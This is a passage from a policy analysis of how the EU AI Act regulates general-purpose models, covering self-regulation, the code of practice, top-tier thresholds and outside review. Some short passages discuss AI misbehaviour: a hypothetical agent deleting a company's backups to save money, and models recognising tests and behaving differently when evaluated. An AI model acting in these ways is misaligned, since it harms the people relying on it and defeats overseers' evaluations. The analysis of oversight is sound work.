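Other lawyers accepted much of this diagnosis but still preferred to regulate how models are used. In *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models*, Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) thought it unrealistic to expect ChatGPT's developers to anticipate every risk in every high-risk use. They thought a company that uses the model to score CVs should carry the high-risk duties for that use. On this point they were closer to France, Germany and Italy than to the AI Now brief.

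But they also wanted some binding duties for developers. Rules against discrimination should apply to the training data, because that is where developers can deal with bias most effectively. Developers should have to report on performance and any harmful content that came up during training. The EU's content moderation rules for platforms should also extend to generative models. Those rules cover services that store what users supply, so they probably miss a chatbot, which writes the text itself.

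Sorting AI systems by purpose fails, but that doesn't settle how strict the rules for models should be. Someone can accept all of Helberger and Diakopoulos's criticism and still want developers to have only a few duties.

### Companies as their own judges

Eight days after the non-paper, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and a group of mostly academics wrote to the leaders of France, Italy and Germany. In the AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), they argued that companies that regulate themselves may put profits before public safety. They found it unclear who would monitor the codes of conduct, how, and with what accountability. They also warned that self-regulation rewards companies that take the risk of investing little in a robust code.

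The last point, about competition, is the most persuasive because it holds even if every developer acts in good faith. Suppose one developer spends three months testing a model and its competitor spends a week. Under a voluntary code, the competitor gets to market first and spends less on tests, so the careful developer has a reason to test less next time. Both companies might prefer a rule that required them both to test properly.

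The letter was less fair on monitoring, since Italy, France and Germany had at least suggested a governance body. But they hadn't named it or required it to check anything, so the critics were right that nobody would have had a duty to monitor compliance. The signatories' fear of a patchwork of company standards was also somewhat overstated, because the codes could have followed the G7's common principles. When they asked for the Act "in its original form", they presumably meant the stricter text then under negotiation, since the original 2021 proposal had no rules for these models.

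Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) argued from the example of social media, where regulators had spent a decade catching up with a technology that companies had developed out of public view. It called for mandatory documentation so that researchers and regulators could study AI models earlier. Its objection that "mandatory self-regulation" is an oxymoron is weaker, since company law already has similar arrangements.

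The Future of Life Institute pointed to Twitter, now X, which had left the EU's voluntary code of practice on disinformation without the Commission being able to stop it. The case shows that a company can leave a voluntary code when it wants to, but one departure under a new owner doesn't establish that AI developers would do the same.

### What a model card leaves out

The Future of Life Institute argued that requiring the proposed model cards would change little, because Google researchers had introduced them in 2019 and developers already used them widely. It also objected that a card contains the developer's own assessment, that no independent person has confirmed. The Institute preferred the Parliament's list of documentation, which also covered foreseeable risks, measures against them, and test results.

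The first complaint is overstated. If model cards were compulsory, a developer could not stop publishing them when competition intensified or the results were embarrassing. Gebru and colleagues, who were critical of self-regulation, also thought model cards useful as one step in a broader evaluation.

The second complaint is stronger. The three governments hoped that other companies would report wrong or incomplete cards. A translation company would soon notice if a model's Polish were worse than described on its card. It would probably never notice a false statement about the training data, and it would have no reason to test whether the model could help someone write malware. Customers can therefore check the parts of a card that affect their own products, but regulators may learn little about the worst risks from those parts.

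The developer may not know much about those risks either. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a company has little reason to build the most powerful hacking tool it can from its own model. If it succeeded, it would have to admit that it was releasing a model people could use for attacks it had no way to prevent. They recommended that outsiders with better incentives lead such tests.

### Hammers, screws and programming languages

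Defenders of the exemption have compared general-purpose AI to a hammer, since nothing in a hammer's design can stop someone from hitting another person with it. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, compared it to the programming language C in a statement quoted on Willison's blog. People can write malware in C, Mensch said, but governments ban the malware and not the language. Hacker, Engel and List compared it to an ordinary screw, which doesn't have to be fit for a combat aircraft because that requirement would make screws too expensive to use in furniture.

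The screw is the best of these analogies, but it shows only that a model should not have to meet the strictest standard for every possible use. Screws still have to be what the seller says they are, and bolts often carry a strength mark so that an aircraft manufacturer can choose the right ones. A model's customers need comparable information about what they are buying.

A hammer's maker is rarely responsible for an assault committed with it. No one can design a hammer that drives nails but can't injure people, an attacker could do much the same damage with a stone, and the maker has no contact with the hammer after selling it. But if the head flies off because of poor workmanship, the maker is responsible, even though the accident happens during use. A model that reveals someone's medical records is much more like the loose hammer head than the assault.

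The Future of Life Institute answered the hammer analogy by comparing AI models to guns. People pull the trigger, but restrictions on making and distributing guns can still reduce deaths. So the fact that people cause the harm isn't enough to rule out duties for makers. That doesn't mean an AI model is as dangerous as a gun, and most requests to a language model have nothing to do with hurting anyone.

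The answer also changes when a tool supplies expertise. A hammer adds force, but its user still has to know what to do. The Future of Life Institute worried about models that could give people instructions for malware, weapons or pathogens. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that a phishing email is an ordinary email with a malicious link, so a model can refuse to write one only by refusing to write emails at all. They also argued that a would-be bioterrorist could already find the information online, and that the laboratory work was the difficult part.

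This was a strong reply in March 2024, but it depends on what models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor sensibly suggested measuring the risk a model adds to what people can already do without it. By that test, they judged that openly released models added little risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Models have since become far better at hacking, so the result may now be different. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a direct response to their essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that deciding which requires case-by-case judgement.

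A developer that hosts its own model also keeps much more control than a toolmaker, as OpenAI had stressed in its white paper. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that misuse is easier to spot in an account's hundreds of requests than in a single one, and proposed that anyone who hosts a model be required to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. So even these critics of model-level safety would impose a binding duty on many developers, though in their role as hosts rather than as makers.

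The hammer comparison fits agents worst. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, such as reducing a company's cloud computing bill. A carpenter chooses every blow of a hammer, but if an agent deletes the company's backups to save money, the user chose only the goal. The company that gave the agent permission to delete files bears part of the responsibility, and so does the developer whose training made it likely to do such a thing. Rules on use can limit an agent's permissions but can do little about its tendency to take harmful actions like this one.

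### Agreement on the conclusion, not the remedy

These critics had different concerns. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024) draws on a distinction between harm from unreliable models, such as discrimination, privacy violations and invented court cases, and harm from people who deliberately misuse capable models, for example in cyberattacks. The AI Now brief is mainly about unreliability, the use of personal data and the power of large companies. The Future of Life Institute shared some of these concerns but put more weight on catastrophic misuse, and some of its allies feared that people could lose control of advanced AI.

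There was some hostility between the camps. AlgoSoc (2023), a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, said the focus on "frontier models" at that November's Bletchley Park summit looked increasingly like "safety washing". The brief called for a definition wide enough to cover Amazon's facial recognition service, and one co-author told Hendrix for *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* (2023) that the group had begun its discussions before ChatGPT came out.

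| Critic | Which models | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gebru and colleagues | All general-purpose AI, including image and speech recognition | Scrutiny of data and design throughout development, with civil society involved |
| European DIGITAL SME Alliance | Cutting-edge models | Developers make models conform as far as possible before sale |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | All foundation models, with exemptions only for public benefit | Third-party assessment before sale, then gradual release |
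| Open Future | All foundation models, with more duties for those in large-scale commercial use | Mandatory documentation and transparency |
| Future of Life Institute | Foundation models | Mandatory testing by the developer and by outsiders |
| Hacker, in December 2023 | All foundation models | Binding safety standards, and no full open release above a certain capability |

The two kinds of harm don't necessarily come from the same models, so it matters which models a law covers. A modest model that half of Europe's employers use can discriminate against more people than the world's most advanced model. Regulators concerned about models helping with cyberattacks would naturally start with the most advanced ones. A law that covered only those models would satisfy part of the second camp but leave most of the first camp's complaints unanswered.

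The camps would also look for different evidence. A regulator can't learn whose data a developer used by testing whether the model can break into a computer network, and may learn little about the model's hacking ability from a thorough audit of its training data. A regulator worried about both problems would need both the test and the audit. Gebru and colleagues distrusted narrow benchmarks partly because a system that is accurate on average may do much worse for racial minorities and women.

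The critics also disagree about open models, which anyone can download. People worried about market power often value these models because they reduce dependence on a few large companies. Hacker acknowledged this benefit but thought the danger outweighed it once models became powerful enough, since users can remove the safety features from a downloaded copy. He proposed that developers be required to keep a model on controlled servers if it exceeded about 10^23 FLOP of training compute, or performance similar to GPT-3.5. Open Future wanted lighter duties for independent open-source developers, who often lack the staff and money to meet the stricter ones.

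Some of the people most worried about catastrophe doubted that AI regulation should start from product law. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, criticised many proposed policies for not addressing the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely. Product law usually focuses on the point of sale. If a model could do serious harm while its developer was still training or testing it, even a strict inspection before sale would come too late to prevent it.

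## The rules the EU adopted: two tiers of models and a code of practice

The final AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model some binding duties and adds stricter ones for the most advanced models. Providers can show they comply by following a code of practice. France, Germany and Italy had also asked for codes, but with no separate top tier and no penalties at first.

### Parliament's Article 28b

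The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. Article 28b of that position covered foundation models before they became part of any product. *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, notes that the article did not cover companies using such a model, although the Act's other rules could still apply to them if they built a high-risk system.

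Before release, a developer would have had to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and document any that it couldn't remove. It would also have had to check its data sources for bias, test the model during development, write instructions for downstream providers and register the model in an EU database. Developers of generative models would have had extra duties, including building safeguards against illegal output and publishing a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

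Article 28b mentioned independent experts as one way to assess a model, but developers could have chosen other ways. It also had only one tier, so a small laboratory that gave its model away under an open-source licence would have had the same obligations as OpenAI. A single tier suited critics who worried about discrimination and personal data, but it was harder to defend for risks that only a few models could pose.

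### The Spanish compromise

Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and had to find a text that both the Parliament and the governments of France, Germany and Italy could accept. On 28 November, ten days after the non-paper, it sent the other member states a proposal containing, according to the Council of the EU document, "only very limited obligations". Codes of practice, a new instrument in these negotiations, would show providers how to meet these obligations. The proposal even included a footnote about a planned recital on using model cards. But Spain kept the two tiers that the three governments had rejected.

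A model could enter the top tier in two main ways, through its training compute or its reach. The law would presume that a model had capabilities on a par with the most advanced ones if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeded 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). It would presume that a model had significant reach once it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The reach test could have put a popular model of modest ability in the top tier.

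Spain understated how much its proposal would require of providers. Every provider, however small, would have had to evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods. Providers would also have had to document the model, inform downstream companies, respect copyright law, summarise their training data and make AI-generated content detectable. Those in the top tier would also have had to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

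The codes, however, were more powerful in this draft than in the final law. A provider that followed an approved code would have been presumed to comply with the duties it covered. A provider outside the code could have relied on other means, including "relevant self- or co-regulatory instruments". So a developer could have argued that a code written entirely by AI companies was enough.

### What changed before the deal

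By 6 December, a revised draft, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, had moved some duties from ordinary models to the top tier and made that tier larger.

| Issue | Spanish note, 28 November | Draft, 6 December | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute for the top tier | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 business users | Enough to presume significant reach | No longer a separate test | One factor the Commission considers |
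| Model evaluation | All models | Top tier | Top tier |
| Adversarial testing (red-teaming) | Described in the documentation where it took place | Top tier | Top tier |
| Energy use | A possible topic for codes | Reporting duty for the top tier | Part of the documentation for all models, with an open-source exemption |
| Effect of following a code | Presumption of compliance | A way to demonstrate compliance | A way to demonstrate compliance |

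The reference to self-regulatory instruments had also gone. A provider that didn't follow a code would need the Commission's approval for its alternative. The final Act weakened this requirement again, so the Commission only assesses the alternative.

There is little public explanation for the tenfold cut in the compute threshold. The Commission suggested after the deal that the aim was to capture the frontier models of the day, according to *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, a garbled copy of a news report on techcom.pages.dev. The Commission also said negotiators had not considered whether the threshold would catch GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. These statements are hard to reconcile, since GPT-4 was the obvious frontier model of 2023, and a garbled copy is weak evidence for either.

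The EU may have chosen the lower threshold because a compute test set at 10^26 FLOP would probably have caught no model on the market. In a statement on 9 December, Hacker (2023) estimated that only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded 10^25. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* noted that 10^26 was also the reporting threshold in an American executive order of October 2023, and Spain may have borrowed the figure from there. Hacker liked the duties for the top tier but thought even 10^25 was too high.

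The negotiators reached their deal around midnight on 8 December. Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, said in his *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023) that the final round lasted 37 hours. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* finds that the deal drew on the substance of the Parliament's text, the structure of the Council's, and parts of the EU's laws on large online platforms.

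### Which models are in the top tier

A general-purpose model must be able to do a wide range of tasks, but the Act has no exact test for this. The draft of 6 December suggested that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, could count. The final recitals adopted this idea, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) quotes it.

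*Article 51* sets out two routes to the top tier, formally called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs there if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also place a model in this tier by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel.

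Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider in such decisions, including the model's size, its training data and compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy and its number of users. The annex keeps Spain's figure of 10,000 business users as a sign of wide reach.

The Commission must update the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can do so without a new law. A recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of generality, capabilities and systemic risk. That standard is hard for any single number to meet, and experts disagree about whether training compute meets it.

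"Systemic risk" has a narrower meaning than the phrase suggests. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines it as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and affects the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. Unfair hiring decisions by a mediocre model would probably not qualify, because they have little to do with advanced capabilities. The AI Now brief's concerns therefore fit poorly into the top tier.

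Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act makes uncertainty a permanent part of the law by turning systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category. A fixed list of dangers would have been easier to apply, but legislators in 2023 could not have known what models would be able to do three years later. With a flexible category, however, a developer may not know exactly which risks it has to assess.

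### How a provider notifies the Commission

*Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. A company planning a training run above 10^25 FLOP may therefore have to report the model long before anyone can use it. The Commission confirms in a 2026 FAQ that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

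The provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it has to support this with evidence about the model's specific characteristics. For example, a provider might try to show that a model trained on an enormous number of weather maps is useless for hacking, if such a model counted as general-purpose at all. If the evidence doesn't convince the Commission, the model stays in the top tier.

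When the Commission itself decides to put a model in the systemic-risk tier, the provider can ask for a review after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of these models, while protecting trade secrets.

### Duties for every provider

All providers of general-purpose models have four main duties under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's copy:

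- keep technical documentation, including information about training and test results, and give it to the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises these models) or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rightholders who have opted out of text and data mining;
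- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, using the AI Office's template.

Only the last of these produces a document that the public is sure to see. The AI Office gets the technical documentation only if it asks for it, and the information for downstream companies may stay confidential. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* requires that information to include, among other things, a general description of the model and the type and origin of the training data, though not the data themselves. This partly solves the problem that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance raised in 2022, because small firms now have a right to information that the Slovenian draft would not have given them.

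Open-source models get a partial exemption. The first two duties don't apply if a developer releases a model under a free licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publishes the parameters and information about the architecture and use. The copyright policy and training summary are still compulsory. The draft of 6 December had put the copyright duty for open models in square brackets, which mark unsettled points in such drafts.

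The exemption is based on the assumption that a company can study an open model for itself. Anyone can download a copy and test its behaviour, but they can't tell from the parameters who wrote the training data or how the developer selected it. A company building on an open model may therefore know less about its origins than one that pays for access to a closed model. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk.

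### What the top tier adds, and what the company does alone

Article 55 requires providers of top-tier models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

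These duties start earlier than a rule about finished products could. They cover risks from development, and so partly answer the complaint that product law usually looks at the point of sale. Still, the developer does most of the work and makes the main decisions itself. Under the Act, it:

1. estimates its own training compute and notifies the Commission if the model crosses the line;
2. chooses the tests and carries them out, or hires others to do so;
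3. judges how serious the remaining risks are and whether its safeguards are good enough;
4. decides when to release the model.

A company that has done its paperwork can release a model without approval from the AI Office or any other authority. The Act doesn't require a notified body to examine the model either, although the code of practice normally calls for outside evaluators. The Commission can demand information, test a model and impose fines.

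### The code of practice

Article 55 doesn't specify which tests a developer should run or how much risk is too much. The 2024 Act left those details for European standards bodies to settle later. Developers that followed the standards would be presumed to comply, but standards take years to write, so the Act provided for codes of practice in the meantime. The code for general-purpose models came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline and three weeks before the duties began to apply.

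The AI Office selected 13 independent, unpaid experts to write the code of practice, most of them specialists in computer science or AI governance. Goethe University's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt* reports that law professors, including Alexander Peukert, handled the copyright rules. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting, and the experts published three drafts for comment. Model developers had their own workshops with the experts, while most other participants could speak only at large plenary meetings. The experts could include a rule without the companies' agreement, but the Commission needed companies to sign the finished code.

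The code has three chapters:

- **Transparency** provides a standard form for documenting a model. It also commits signatories to answer reasonable requests from downstream providers within 14 days.
- **Copyright** covers the policy that the Act requires, including measures to make copyright-infringing output less likely.
- **Safety and Security** applies only to the top tier. Signatories set out in advance how much risk they will accept, then assess each model before release. They must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

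Under the safety chapter, companies commit in advance to a standard for acceptable risk, which makes it harder to relax the standard after a disappointing test result, but each company chooses its own. The code requires measurable criteria, and the AI Office receives a report explaining why the company considers the risks acceptable, so the regulator should at least be able to see when a standard is unreasonably lax. The public may see much less, since signatories publish summaries only when necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk.

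An article in Verfassungsblog (2025) argued that the third draft of the code demanded more than the Act did, and that the Commission would exceed its powers by approving it unchanged. This objection is weakened by the fact that companies are free not to sign. But a voluntary code can become close to compulsory if the regulator treats every company that doesn't sign with suspicion.

### What signing brings, and who signed

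A provider that signs the code must still comply with the Act (Kroet, 2025). It can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still find that it broke the law. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may take those commitments into account when setting fines. A provider that doesn't sign has to explain its own methods and can expect more requests for information.

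Signatories also have a place on a task force led by the AI Office, which coordinates guidance, technical developments and research. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had joined. The task force could help the AI Office keep up with the technology, but it also gives supervised companies regular access to the people who interpret the rules.

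The Commission's first list of signatories, on 1 August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic and the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed. Elon Musk's company xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any part of the code. In January 2026 it was still the best-known company that had not signed, and the large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either.

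Meta did sign a different code in 2026, which covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content, not systemic risk. The European Commission lists Meta among its example signatories.

The Commission wrote in its 2026 answers that most of the relevant providers of advanced models had signed the general-purpose code and were implementing it. The companies that haven't signed are a minority, but they matter because they include Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have all released models that people can download and keep. The Act's duties still apply to these companies when they put a model on the EU market, so refusing to sign the code doesn't leave them to regulate themselves.

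### Self-regulation, co-regulation or ordinary law

Companies can't opt out of the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and can face fines for breaking them, so this system isn't self-regulation.

For models outside the top tier, the rules are mostly ordinary disclosure law, with a code that describes good documentation. The rules for the top tier are better described as co-regulation, because the law requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks and the code sets out how to do so. This co-regulation is unusual because independent experts wrote the code, whereas trade bodies or companies often write such codes.

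The July 2026 amendment made it clearer that the code is voluntary. Under the 2024 wording of Article 56, the Commission could approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, which might have made that code the only accepted way to comply, even for companies that hadn't signed it. The amendment removed this power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the legal duties, and it can still write common rules itself if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. Article 53 still refers to an "approved" code, which presumably now means one that has passed this assessment.

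The checking is closer to internal control. This was a partial success for France, Germany and Italy, because companies still decide whether to release a model and a code of practice supplies most of the detail. Their critics got legal duties for developers and a regulator that can enforce them, but no requirement that someone else agree a model is safe before it goes on sale.

### One CV-screening tool under four texts

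In the earlier example, a small software firm turns a large developer's language model into a CV sorter for a supermarket chain. Suppose the tool gives older applicants lower scores, partly because of patterns the model learned from its training data. Bird & Bird's *EU reaches deal on AI Act* (2023) confirms that employment was still a high-risk area in the December deal, so the software firm is the provider of a high-risk system under all four texts. The texts differ mainly in what they require of the model's developer.

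| Text | The model's developer | The software firm | If the developer fails in its duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenian draft, 2021 | No binding duties | All high-risk duties | Nothing to enforce |
| French draft, 2022 | Most high-risk requirements, checked by the developer itself, and information for the firm | All high-risk duties | Authorities can enforce the Act |
| Non-paper, 2023 | A model card | All high-risk duties | The firm can report it; no sanctions at first |
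| Final Act | Documentation, information for the firm, a copyright policy and a training summary; testing and risk reduction if the model is in the top tier | All high-risk duties, from December 2027 | The firm can complain to the Commission, which can impose fines |

Slovenia's solution was simple but hard on the firm, which alone would have been responsible for the age bias, even if the developer refused to tell it anything about the training data.

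Under the French draft, the developer would have had to apply the rules on data and accuracy with hiring in mind. The Council of the EU's text also required the developer to give the firm the information it needed to comply. A developer that qualified for one of the exemptions would have had neither obligation.

Under the non-paper from Italy, France and Germany, the model card would have included the results of studies on bias. The firm might have learned of the problem from the card and chosen another model. But the developer would not have had to look for age bias in particular, or to reduce it.

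The final Act gives the firm a legal right to information about the model's limitations, which should cover a known age bias. But the minimum list in Annex XII, unlike the non-paper, doesn't mention bias studies. Unless the model is in the top tier, these provisions don't require the developer to fix the bias. Even in the top tier, the developer could argue that unfair CV scores have nothing to do with advanced capabilities. For this fault, the French draft would have required more of the developer than the final Act does.

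The firm can complain to the Commission if the developer doesn't supply the required information or breaks the rules for the top tier. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the channel for these complaints. It gives a small company some leverage over a supplier it probably can't afford to sue.

The firm usually doesn't become a provider of the model by training it a little further on old job applications. Under the European Commission's guidelines, which its *General FAQ* introduces, the rough test is whether a company used more than a third of the original training compute to modify the model. A small firm would rarely come close. If the supermarket instead asked an ordinary chatbot to rank its applicants, it could become the provider of a high-risk system, because it would have given the chatbot that purpose.

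The July 2026 amendment has delayed the firm's obligations. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the high-risk rules for tools like this one will apply only from 2 December 2027. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, with a transition period until August 2027 for models already on the market. So in December 2026 the developer of a new model has to document it, while the firm that uses it to rank job applicants does not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. Slovenia had proposed the reverse, with requirements for the firm but not for the developer. For now, an older applicant with a complaint about the tool has to rely mainly on employment discrimination and data protection law.

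## The case for outside review of the most capable models

The final Act leaves the developers of the most capable models to test them and decide when to release them. People who want outsiders involved in those decisions worry mostly about hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and less about tools that screen CVs. Some developers already allow outside reviews by agreement, so there is now some evidence about what such reviews can find.

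### From what a model can do to who should check it

Developers train a model on an enormous amount of text and code, then test it to find out which abilities it has gained. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's August assessment of the dangers of its own models, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". Some dangerous abilities are predictable. A developer that trains a model to be excellent at programming should expect it to get better at finding security holes too, but won't know how much better until somebody tests the model.

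The people harmed by a model may also have had no part in choosing it. If a translation model is bad, the companies that bought it lose money and switch to another. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the patients suffer, but they can't respond by switching models because they aren't the ones using it. Customer complaints push developers to fix ordinary faults, but the criminal has no reason to complain about a model that did what he wanted.

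The developer earns money from a release, falls behind competitors if it waits, and holds nearly all the evidence about whether the release is safe. Even an honest developer may misjudge that evidence, because tests for dangerous capabilities can give ambiguous results, and a company with a launch date is likely to read them more optimistically than someone without one.

Supporters conclude that someone other than the developer should check its models. This assumes that the reviewer would add something, but one who knows less than the developer and sees only part of the evidence might not. An alternative is to make developers pay for the damage their models cause and let them decide how much checking is worthwhile. Liability works well for moderate harm that a court can trace, but badly if the damage is more than the company could pay or if nobody can prove which model an attacker used. The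 case for outside review is therefore strongest for rare and very large harms.

### How aviation, medicines and company accounts compare

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a system of outside audits for leading AI companies. They complain that advanced AI gets less independent scrutiny than aviation, consumer products and finance.

Aviation has the strictest numerical limits. A safety-critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation (10^-9 per hour), according to Levy and Perl (2026) in *Bounding the Black Box*. They write that no recorded commercial crash was caused by a failure of software certified under the industry's standard. But engineers can specify what flight-control software should do in every foreseeable condition, and nobody has such a specification for a chatbot. A model's safeguards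 must also withstand people trying to get round them, while flight-control software mostly has to cope with weather and worn parts.

Aviation's record is also less reassuring than it looks. The US regulator let Boeing's own staff do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The software involved largely worked as specified, but the specification was bad, so a count of software failures can leave out those crashes.

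Drug companies usually run and pay for the trials of their own medicines. The regulator decides what evidence it needs, can inspect the underlying data, and can refuse approval. Outside review can therefore leave much of the testing to the developer, which is useful for AI because developers have most of the computing power and expertise. But a drug stays the same after approval, while developers update their models and customers connect them to new tools. Nobody can run a trial to find out how often a model causes a catastrophe, the way a drug trial counts how many patients recover with and without the drug. Drug trials also take years, and a model would be obsolete by the time one finished.

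Financial audit is the closest comparison to what AI developers have now, because in both cases the company chooses its reviewer. But the law requires large companies to get an audit, auditors face penalties for negligence, and accounting standards define what correct accounts look like. No standard defines an acceptably safe model nearly as precisely. Audits can still fail badly. For years, EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020 when €1.9 billion turned out to be missing.

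### What a reviewer needs to see

A tester who can only send queries to a model can prove that it has a dangerous capability, but can't easily prove that it lacks one. The model may fail a test because the tester gave it poor instructions, or it may refuse, which is evidence about its safeguards rather than what it could do without them. Testers who want to measure capability therefore ask for a version with the safeguards switched off.

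Testers can learn more if they have access to the model's internals. They can train the model a little further, which may bring out abilities that refusals normally hide. They can also examine its internal calculations and look for signs that it recognises a test and behaves differently as a result. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that such recognition may be more common than the company believes.

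Neither kind of access shows a reviewer how the developer uses the model internally, how well it secures its computers, or what it left out of its published reports. The reviewer needs company records and interviews with staff to find that out.

| Reviewer | Usual access | What the review can establish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted testers | Queries, sometimes with safeguards off | Whether the model can carry out a particular dangerous task | The developer usually sets the scope and timing |
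| Independent auditors | Company records and interviews, often with access to the model | Whether the developer's claims fit its evidence, and whether it follows its own rules | Without a law behind them, they need the company's permission |
| Government institutes | Queries to unreleased versions with safeguards off, sometimes model internals | Whether a model poses dangers that take security expertise to judge | An institute may have no power over the release |
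| Licensing authority | Whatever it demands as a condition of approval | Whether the model meets a legal standard | Somebody has to write a standard clear enough to justify a refusal |

Of these, only a licensing authority can stop a release. Some bills in the US Congress would create one for advanced models, but the AI Act does not.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits from 1 to 4 by how much confidence they can give. The Decoder describes Level 1 as roughly today's practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access. Level 4 would be "treaty-grade", which presumably means rival governments could rely on it.

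Useful information also comes from people who have no contract with the developer. Longpre and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that developers should accept standardized reports of flaws from outside researchers and protect those researchers from legal action. They also wanted a way to share each report with other companies whose models might have the same flaw. Software companies have handled security bugs in much the same way for years.

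### The code's rule on outside evaluators

The Safety and Security chapter of the code of practice goes further than the Act. Its signatories commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a top-tier model, in addition to running their own tests, with two exceptions:

- The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model whose risks the developer has already assessed.
- The developer looked for qualified evaluators early on, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

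The first exception avoids unnecessary work on minor updates. But the developer makes the comparison itself, so it may skip the outside evaluation when its own tests have missed something. The second exception was probably unavoidable in 2025, when few organisations could do this work. A developer that made little effort to find an outside evaluator could still use it, although it would have to justify itself to the AI Office.

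The code's evaluators test a model but do not audit the company that made it, and they have no veto. Companies can decline to sign the code, and even providers of most high-risk systems carry out their own conformity assessments. It therefore goes too far to read the Act and the code as implying a need for independent auditors, as Fortune (2026) noted some people have done.

### What experts expected in 2024

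*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 specialists on 27 possible safety measures, conducted while the experts appointed by the AI Office were still drafting the code. The respondents judged how well each measure would reduce four kinds of harm: disruption of critical sectors; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and bias and discrimination. Depending on the harm, 62–87% agreed that outside audits before release would be effective, and 98% thought such audits technically feasible. Similar shares, 63–83%, supported having outsiders examine the developer's own testing procedure.

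The survey is weaker support for outside review than it looks. Between 70% and 86% of respondents also endorsed risk assessments before release, which a company can carry out itself, so it doesn't show that they expected outsiders to do better. The questions assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it, which is what sceptics of auditing doubt. Only 7.9% of respondents worked in industry, and three of the six authors were at the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for stricter rules.

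### METR's work inside Anthropic

The best evidence on what a reviewer with deep access can find comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. From August to October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, a question nobody could have answered by querying Claude. If AI makes progress much faster, developers and regulators have less time to understand each model before the next one arrives.

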